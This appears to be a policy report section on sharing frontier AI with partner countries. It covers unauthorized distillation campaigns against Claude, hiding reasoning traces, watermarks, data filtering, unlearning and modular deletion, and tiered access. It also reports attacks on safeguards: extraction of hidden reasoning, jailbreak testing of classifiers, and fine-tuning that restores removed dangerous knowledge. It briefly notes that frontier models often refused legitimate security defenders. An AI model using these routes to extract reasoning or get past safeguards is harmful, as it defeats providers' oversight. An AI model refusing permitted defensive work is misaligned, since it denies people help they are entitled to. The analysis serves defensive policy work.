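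Smaller experiments are affordable, but they need the right comparisons. DeepSeek came close with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, testing reinforcement learning without distillation and distillation without reinforcement learning. It did not test the combination, which a serious developer would use. Testing it could show how much of the benefit of distillation remains after extensive reinforcement learning, the point on which Lambert and the US agencies disagree.

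The model trained without distilled data should also get a realistic substitute, because a company that lost access to Claude would pay experts, generate examples with its own model or use a freely available one. Comparing training on Claude's answers with training on no substitute data would therefore exaggerate what the company gains from Claude. For an AI bargain, the relevant figure is how much more the student model gains from Claude than from the best other teacher the recipient could use.

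### Kimi K3 and the transfer of hacking skill

A good estimate of the average gain could still mislead if some abilities transfer much better than others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a dangerous ability in their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside Google's Chrome browser, and awards credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The American models reached the last and most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, for an average of 20 flaws, while K3 did not reach it for any.

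In the other test, a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times. A low success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying, because ten independent attempts with a one-in-ten chance each would give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, but the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

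The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains the model's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a student trained on Claude's answers would see plenty of ordinary programming but few working attacks. The institutes had switched off such filters on the American models, so they measured abilities that a paying customer could hardly have copied. If the explanation is right, refusing dangerous requests protects against distillation as well as direct misuse.

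The institutes did not draw this conclusion, and their results fit other explanations. Moonshot may have put little effort into hacking skills, or K3 may be behind on long, difficult tasks of every kind. An earlier CAISI evaluation also gives some reason to doubt the conclusion. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Safety filters do not block mathematics, so they cannot explain the small gain there. A better test would compare K3 with American models on equally hard programming tasks, some that the filters block and some that they allow. If K3 lagged equally on both, the filters would probably not be the cause.

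## How well API-only access holds against unauthorized distillation

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so a provider that keeps the weights on its own computers must still control who can query the model and how much each answer reveals. Unauthorized distillation, which breaks the provider's terms or evades its access limits, tests those controls. Nearly all the public evidence on it comes from American AI companies and the US government, which both have a stake in the issue.

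### The disclosed campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

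*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest campaign then known. By September, Anthropic had detected campaigns by seven Chinese labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), and its count for Alibaba had grown about fivefold. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

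| Anthropic's disclosure in 2026 | Company | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | about 24,000 for all three companies |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | |
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | |
| June | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | about 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | more than 3,500 |
| September | Moonshot | over 23 million | – |

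The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they should not be added together. Unless Anthropic later found many exchanges it had missed, more than 120 million of the 151 million took place after 5 June, so detecting the campaign evidently did not end it. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10 to 26 percent as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train the model underlying R1.

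On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies offered no direct evidence that the government directed the extraction.

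The agencies link DeepSeek's campaign to the training of V3 and R1. But apart from the GPT-4 variants, every American model they list for DeepSeek came out after R1's release in January 2025, so those models could have helped only with later DeepSeek versions.

On 30 September, OpenAI added an accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes operators who manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that it gave no hard evidence.

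All these counts could be too high or too low. Resellers mix a lab's requests with those of unrelated customers, so a provider that attributes a whole cluster of accounts to one company may count some students and programmers as distillers. It would also miss any conversations the company bought from someone else. Not every exchange counted is used for training, since developers discard much of what they collect.

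A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. Some American companies have objected to the wider campaign against distillation. Caixin Global reports that in July Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers to use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction and leave ordinary distillation alone.

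### Why no provider sees the whole pattern

Anyone can reach a leading model through the developer's own API, a cloud platform that also hosts the model, an aggregator that offers many companies' models through one account, or a reseller. A distiller can spread its requests over all of these and over several competing models. Each provider sees only a fraction of the traffic, and an intermediary may have removed the information that would link it to the rest. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

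Most of the resellers' customers have nothing to do with distillation. Uren describes a grey market in mainland China that serves professors, students, software developers and hobbyists, often at 70 to 90 percent below official prices. Resellers keep prices low partly by using free trial credits and splitting one subscription among several people. Some also cheat by charging for a frontier model and supplying answers from a cheaper one. A lab that collects its training data this way may therefore be training on answers from a weaker model than it thinks.

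Resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. This is especially hard to stop because the questions come from real people with ordinary purposes, so no detector could find anything odd about them. Anthropic says some labs have obtained similar material by secretly passing their own users' requests to Claude and keeping the answers. Some of the conversations that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot passed to Claude contained sensitive information from individuals and large multinational companies.

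The agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers. But SecureWorld points out that competing companies have no established way to share information on the proposed scale, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would organize the sharing or what legal protection participants would have. Honest customers would also lose privacy, because matching accounts across companies means exchanging records of who asked for what.

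### Identity checks and usage patterns

Providers can verify customers' identities. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories that fraudulent applicants used most. But grey-market intermediaries get past phone, payment and identity checks, and Uren reports that some recruit people in low-income countries to pass in-person checks. Stricter checks would therefore burden small organisations and applicants from poor countries most, many of whom an AI bargain is meant to serve.

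Providers also look for unusual behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of a request for expert data analysis, which looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for groups of accounts whose activity rises and falls together.

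Volume alone is a poor guide to whether an account is being used for distillation. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges, spread evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, come to about 26 per account per day, which one person could type. At the later peak, the average was roughly 850 per account per day. That requires software, but so do legitimate uses such as running coding agents overnight.

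Even an accurate detector would flag many innocent customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1 percent would still leave about 10,000 honest customers flagged. If the provider responds by asking for more documents, those customers are only inconvenienced, but a sudden ban could shut down a business that has built its product on the model.

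### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can also make each answer less useful for training by hiding the reasoning trace or showing only a summary. OpenAI tested this by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Those trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

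Hiding reasoning traces helps prevent distillation only if users can't extract them. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, collecting 800,000 traces, the number used to train the models distilled from R1, would take about 1.5 million attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 400 million against GPT-6.2 Astra. The latter is more than twice the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

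That comparison assumes every attempt has the same small chance of success. An attacker who found one reliable method could use it repeatedly until OpenAI noticed, so the average success rate matters less than how quickly the company finds and closes a gap. The test also covers only the attacks that OpenAI thought to try. And hiding the reasoning traces doesn't stop a developer from using the model to write practice problems, clean data or grade a student model's work.

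O'Shei objects that honest customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them. When an AI agent works through a long task, the first sign that it has gone wrong is often in its reasoning, and a customer who can't see that reasoning may find out only after the agent has deleted something. OpenAI's API now also drops the protected reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message in the conversation. This closes one route to extraction but presumably makes the API harder to use for developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons.

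### Altered answers and watermarks

The agencies' most contentious recommendation is that providers secretly alter their answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. SecureWorld lists shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the solution, and changes in style as possible alterations. The provider would not tell the customer, because a distiller who knew could switch accounts. But it would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, whose measurements would otherwise be wrong.

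Giving suspected distillers wrong answers would achieve little, because distillers already filter out most errors, and a customer wrongly suspected might not notice the errors. The altered answer therefore has to be correct while teaching a student model as little as possible.

Shallower reasoning makes a model's answers less useful for distillation, but it will often make them less useful for teaching people too, so someone using the model as a tutor would lose much of its value. Varying the style or the route to the solution harms customers less but is probably less effective, since the distiller can use its own model to rewrite the answers in a uniform way. A convincing experiment would have to include this rewriting step and measure how much worse the answers became for ordinary users. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make its answers less useful for distillation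 without degrading them for legitimate customers.

The Next Web emphasises the harm done by false positives, since each one is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. The detector imagined above could do this to tens of thousands of people. Now that the recommendation is public, any heavy user who gets a disappointing answer has reason to wonder whether it was made worse on purpose.

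A watermark is meant to prove afterwards that copying took place. The provider might use a secret rule to split the vocabulary in half for each token and slightly favour one half. About 50 percent of the tokens in ordinary text would come from the favoured half, compared with perhaps 52 percent in watermarked text. The standard deviation of that share is 0.5/√n for n independent tokens, so at 10,000 tokens a two-point excess is four standard deviations, which is strong evidence against chance.

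If a student trained on the answers picked up a quarter of the bias, the provider would need 16 times as much text, or 160,000 tokens, which it could get cheaply from any publicly available model. Real tokens are not independent, so the provider would actually need more, and a distiller could weaken the signal by paraphrasing the answers or mixing in other data. The bias would also slightly restrict the model's choice of words for honest users. The provider might falsely accuse a developer that trained on public web pages full of Claude's writing, because the developer's model might pick up the same bias even if the developer had never sent Claude a question.

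Better evidence alone would not win a lawsuit. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that American companies have preferred lobbying to litigation because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Watermarks could be more useful under a treaty, which could define the offence and allow inspectors to test members' models.

### Restricting who can buy

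A provider can also sell its best model only to selected customers, or delay its general release. With a few hundred customers, it could examine each one closely, and a fraudulent account would be much harder to hide. But everyone else would have to go without the model.

The US government briefly went further in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Uren thinks the controls would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. According to the agencies' advisory, Moonshot still extracted significant data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3.

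Selective release also fails if the distiller can find another good teacher model. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a November Reuters report that Moonshot began distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said that Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes. Meta also released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model in August. Anyone can download them, so API safeguards cannot protect that model.

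### The delay to GLM-5.5

The same Reuters report offers the best evidence so far that the defences work. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. Two people told Reuters it was behind schedule, and one of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Another person said safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work too.

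These sources are few and anonymous, but their account is awkward for the companies, which gain nothing by appearing to depend on American models. However, it is more comfortable for a company to blame a late product on outside interference than on its own engineering. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many weights as the 750-billion-weight model Z.AI has been building on, and that increase alone could cause delays.

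The delay was also short when Reuters reported it on 26 November. The sources feared a longer delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond, because of a new US rule on overseas computing power. Moonshot's warning that the time between its major releases could double was also about computing power, not distillation.

Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It is built on the existing 750-billion-weight model, and Z.AI said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion weights. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the company's previous gains came mainly from reinforcement learning, which needs practice environments and infrastructure that it can't simply distill from another model. If so, even perfect safeguards against distillation would remove only a modest part of what Z.AI relies on.

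At most, this shows that safeguards can delay a distiller. Reuters' sources did not say how many of the lost weeks were due to safeguards rather than other problems, and a company that switches to a different teacher model may recover some of that time.

### When the recipient is a treaty partner

All these cases involve companies that the provider wanted to keep out. Under an AI bargain, the recipient's ministries, universities and firms would have legitimate accounts, so identity checks would confirm only that a partner was using the access it had been promised.

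Many people use grey-market resellers only because they can't buy a subscription in their own country. Legal access would help the provider by drawing away some of these honest customers, who help conceal distillation, though resellers would keep those who come for the discount.

But a limit on volume would no longer help much. Suppose 10 million people in the partner country each make five requests a day, or 50 million in total. The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models would be 1.6 percent of one day's traffic, and Alibaba's alleged peak of 3 million exchanges would be 6 percent. A limit low enough to prevent distillation would also prevent most of the benefit.

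The recipient might not need to send special requests. If its citizens reached the model through a national app, the government could save their conversations and train on them, perhaps with their consent. The provider could prevent this by running the app itself and keeping the records, but then the citizens' questions would be stored on a foreign company's computers, and the government could do little to check the quality of the service.

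Secretly altering answers would be worse still, because a partner that discovered it could reasonably say the leader had broken the agreement and might leave on those grounds. Hiding the model's reasoning is easier to defend because the provider can hide it from every customer equally. But a government that uses a model to decide benefit claims or review court files has a strong case for seeing how the model reached its conclusions. The provider could release reasoning traces for individual disputed cases, which would support an appeal without supplying hundreds of thousands of training examples.

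Most of the remaining protection has to come from the recipient's side. The agreement could prohibit training on the provider's answers, let inspectors examine the data behind any large training run, and have them test the finished models for watermarks. Inspectors would first have to find the training, and a small student model trained for a single skill would be the easiest violation to hide.

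## Sharing a model while withholding its dangerous abilities

A leader that cannot stop a partner from training on its model's answers can try to share a model without its dangerous abilities. Developers can leave material on a dangerous subject out of the training data, train on everything and then try to erase the dangerous knowledge (known as unlearning), or keep the ability and block requests for it. Blocking usually relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that check questions and answers for signs of misuse.

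The methods differ most when the recipient holds the model's weights. Classifiers then offer no protection, because the recipient can remove them, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Fine-tuning can usually undo unlearning within a few hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a batch of examples. Leaving the dangerous data out of training is harder to undo, because the recipient has to teach the model the missing subject rather than recover what it had already learned.

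### Leaving the data out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and removed text related to biological weapons for the others. To find that text, they flagged the roughly 8 percent of documents that contained at least two keywords from a list. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, while a milder one used a small classifier to put harmless documents back during the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

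The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four options gave the right answer 46 percent of the time on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the model rates each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

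To test what a recipient with the weights could do, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models that relied on safeguards added after training.

Three hundred million tokens is still only about 0.05 percent of the model's original training data, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the recipient already had suitable text. Finding that text could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research datasets and tests they drew on cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting the text could stop an amateur, but probably not a government with its own biologists.

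Later experiments suggest that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Filtering by word also slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

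Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which biologists use to predict how proteins behave. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at most others, and the effect was again greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for under $80. This took less than half a percent of the computation used in the original training, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The missing data was also easy to find, because most of it is public.

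If the cost rose in proportion to a model's size, restoring a model with a trillion weights would cost about $27,000. This estimate extrapolates a long way from small protein models, but it would have to be far too low for the cost to deter a state.

A recipient may be able to supply the missing facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models each question with a summary of its paper. The filtered models answered well, even though they had never learned the facts in training. The researchers note that anyone able to find such documents could also read them unaided, which limits how much the model adds. It would add more if it could combine many papers or spot errors in a plan, which the test did not measure.

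### Unlearning and removable modules

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues tested a version called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. When the model was not fine-tuned, circuit breaking protected about as well as filtering, and it also kept the model from using dangerous documents supplied with a question. Combining it with filtering worked better than either alone, but no combination held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given dangerous documents.

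Circuit breaking failed quickly under fine-tuning, even on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, so an honest partner could restore the dangerous knowledge by accident while adapting such a model to its own language or legal system. The filtered models did not have this problem, because encyclopaedia articles taught them nothing about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford found a similar difference with another unlearning method, which took 13 times fewer tokens to undo than it took to restore a model trained with the medical words removed.

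Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to make dangerous knowledge removable from the start. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. During training, text on virology always changes the virology module but changes the rest of the model only part of the time, so knowledge of virology collects in the module. The developer can later delete the module, or leave it in for a trusted customer. The researchers used four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, each of which can be kept or deleted, so one training run yielded 16 versions of the model.

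A leader could use GRAM to keep the complete model and give partners a reduced one without paying for a second training run. In models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data. It also worked better when labels were missing, which matters because nobody can label all the text on the internet correctly. When the researchers labelled only half the data, filtered models did as well on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training, while GRAM models did as well as one 60 percent of the way through.

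GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the researchers fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than *Deep Ignorance* used. They expect a recipient with more data or computing power to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic, which took part in the research, writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

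### Tiered access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic kept the dangerous abilities in its most capable models and restricted who could use them. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says a main reason was the model's skill at writing exploits, which turn a software flaw into a working attack. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to.

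Glasswing's members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic provided $100 million in credits so that members could fix flaws in their software before similar models became widely available. According to TechSpot, about 150 organisations received the preview, and users reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems.

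In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, which it describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its classifiers flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled it instead and the user was notified. Flagged requests included those about hacking, most of those about biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation. *Behold Mythos!* adds requests about building cutting-edge AI to the list. Mythos 5 was the same model without the hacking safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking ones. The June export controls interrupted access to both models within days.

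Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but the rate varies widely between users. A novelist might never notice the classifiers, while a biologist would get the weaker model, Opus 4.8, for most of her work. A state that joined a bargain for help with vaccines or crop diseases would also mainly get Opus 4.8, unless its scientists were admitted to the biology programme.

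The classifiers performed well against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one that would work on every kind of request and found none, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic doubts that it can fully prevent such jailbreaks, and aims to make finding them so slow and difficult that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Detection depends on seeing customers' traffic, so this approach wouldn't work for a model running on a partner's own machines.

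OpenAI first restricted GPT-5.6 mainly by limiting who could use it. On 26 June it gave a preview to about 20 companies, whose participation the US government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. It argued that such limits should not become the long-term norm because they keep the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders and partners abroad.

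OpenAI also trained the preview model to refuse prohibited requests, and classifiers could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. In August the company offered vetted defenders a less restricted version, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders had been running into frequent refusals from frontier models.

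| Model | First offered in 2026 | Who could use it at first | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Selected organisations in Glasswing | The whole model, from everyone else |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Anyone | Its own answers on hacking and most biology and chemistry |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Glasswing partners | Little on hacking |
| GPT-5.6 | June | About 20 companies | The whole model, from everyone else; prohibited help, from those companies |
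| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | Vetted defenders | Less than GPT-5.6 on hacking |

Fable 5 is the more useful precedent for an AI bargain, because most users got most of the benefit immediately. The GPT-5.6 preview depended less on classifiers, but gave excluded customers nothing from the new model. Both approaches leave open which foreign institutions belong in the trusted tier. A partner country's power companies and hospitals need to find flaws in their software as much as American ones do. But in some countries the agency that defends networks belongs to an intelligence service that also breaks into them, and checking the agency's identity would not reveal whether it was using the model for defense or attack.

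A restriction by one company also achieves less if a competitor sells something similar. According to Epoch AI, sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe. Either the tests did not measure what made Mythos Preview more dangerous, or the danger was less immediate than Anthropic feared, in which case Glasswing delayed useful access for little gain in safety.

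### Where dangerous and useful skills overlap

Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why it worked on weapons-related biology, while others' attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic language had mixed results. Facts about a particular pathogen or chemical come from a specialist literature, and a model is unlikely to work them out from novels and news reports, but it can learn toxic language from almost any large collection of text.

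Hacking is harder to separate because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently, which are much of what customers pay for. Removing hacking manuals from the training data would leave those abilities in place.

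The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that Beam's developers filtered its training data to remove collections of exploits, malware source code and practical guidance for attackers, and also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. They tested it on 50 hacking challenges, of which 35 were easy or medium, and rated its offensive ability "competent but clearly bounded". Without an unfiltered copy of Beam for comparison, there is no way to tell whether the filtering limited this ability or the model would have been no better without it.

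GRAM's cybersecurity module does not settle the matter either. Roland and colleagues trained it on security research papers, then deleted it and measured how well the model predicted such papers. A model could become much worse at predicting them and still be good at finding flaws in code, a skill it learned from the general programming data. The researchers warn that clean separation may be impossible when dangerous and useful abilities overlap heavily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise lists offensive hacking and defensive security as a pair that filtering may be unable to separate.

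Attempts to suppress a model's hacking ability can also make it less useful for legitimate security work. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trained models to treat marked text as hazardous. In biology, mixing in general encyclopaedia articles preserved the models' other knowledge. Cybersecurity also required thousands of harmless documents about security, because the safe and dangerous material was so similar that the model tended to refuse both.

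A provider can let a model help customers find and repair security flaws but have it refuse to write exploits. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, which makes this restriction easier to maintain. But finding a flaw is already part of an attack, and the customer can use another model for the rest.

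As models improve at reasoning, leaving specialist biology literature out of their training may remove less of their ability in biology. Anthropic asked its Mythos-class models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. It had not trained them for this task, yet they outperformed specialised protein models by reasoning about the biology.

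### What harmless answers teach together

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) that training open models on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs closed about 40 percent of the gap in a dangerous capability between the open models and an unrestricted frontier model. A classifier that checks answers one at a time can therefore judge each one correctly and still fail to stop a model trained on them from gaining dangerous capability.

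The January result weakens the suggestion that Claude's filters explain why Kimi K3 lags at hacking. Filters may reduce how much of a dangerous skill passes to a student model, but the result, though from a different field, shows that a good deal can still pass. A provider therefore can't measure how much has passed by counting the harmful answers that got through the filters.

A provider has to look at many requests together to limit this kind of learning. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and Fable 5's distillation classifier has a related purpose. Neither measure would do much to limit what a treaty partner could learn if its ordinary traffic already contained such answers.

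## Local custody of model weights and the hosted alternative

Classifiers and logs of users' queries protect a model only while its provider runs it, and many governments would rather run it themselves. Under local custody, the recipient holds the weights on hardware it controls, so nobody abroad can read its queries or withdraw the model. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) counts nearly 130 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from about 40 in 2024. These projects mainly build national models or secure domestic computing power, but governments have the same reasons to want a foreign model's weights.

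### Why governments want to hold the weights

A ministry that uses a foreign model to process benefit claims needs to know that the model will still be available next year. The White House's science office offers partners packages of American chips, cloud services and models, which its director, Michael Kratsios, says will help them build "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology". Chavez notes that the office has not guaranteed uninterrupted access or a right to keep operating if US policy changes. After the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. That month France declared military AI an essential security interest. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces said in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) that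 it must control any dependencies it accepts.

Governments also worry about foreign law. Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can compel a company under US jurisdiction to hand over records it controls, even if it stores them in Frankfurt or Mumbai. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework therefore counts reducing dependence on non-EU technology as part of sovereignty. Chavez cautions that some European requirements of this kind are trade barriers presented as security measures.

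Armed forces and intelligence agencies can't send some questions to a foreign company, because the questions would reveal what they are working on. France is addressing this with a classified AI supercomputer at Mont-Valérien, outside Paris. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces said in 2024 that the machine would have no internet connection and that only French citizens with security clearance would maintain it.

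Some countries also want their own models to meet local needs and build local expertise. India's electronics ministry defined sovereign AI in 2025 as a nation's ability to develop and manage AI independently, partly to "address specific local needs", and the country funds models for Indian languages. South Korea runs a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Building such models also gives local engineers experience they would not get from using a finished one.

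Regulators may want to inspect a model that helps decide court cases or medical treatment. Testing its answers can miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger. With access to the weights, regulators can also study the model's internal processing, although the methods are imperfect.

### Adapting a model that the provider keeps

The simplest hosted alternative is retrieval. The customer keeps a library of documents, such as statutes and court rulings. Its software searches the library for passages relevant to each question and sends them with the question to the provider's model. Because this doesn't require changing the weights, an answer can draw on a new law as soon as the customer adds it to the library. The customer can also take its library to another provider. But the provider's computers process every question and passage, and retrieval does little to help a model with a language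 it handles badly.

In supervised fine-tuning through an API, the customer uploads example questions with good answers, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a grader, usually a program that scores answers, and the provider trains the model to produce answers that score well. A tax authority could write a grader that checks whether the model has calculated a bill correctly. In both cases the provider keeps the adapted weights, and can screen the training data and test the resulting model for dangerous abilities before anyone uses it.

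Hosted services can do this cheaply with a low-rank adapter. The provider leaves each large table of weights, W, unchanged and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

adapted weights = W + B × A

If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 256,000 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. The provider can store a separate adapter for each customer and run them all on one copy of the model.

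Adapters tend to match full fine-tuning when the training set is small and fall behind when the model has to learn from a lot of new text. They suit reinforcement fine-tuning well. A pass/fail grader supplies at most one bit of information per attempt, so 100,000 attempts supply at most 100,000 bits, which even the single adapter above can store. Teaching a model a language it barely knows may take billions of words, and a small adapter could limit how much of the language it learns.

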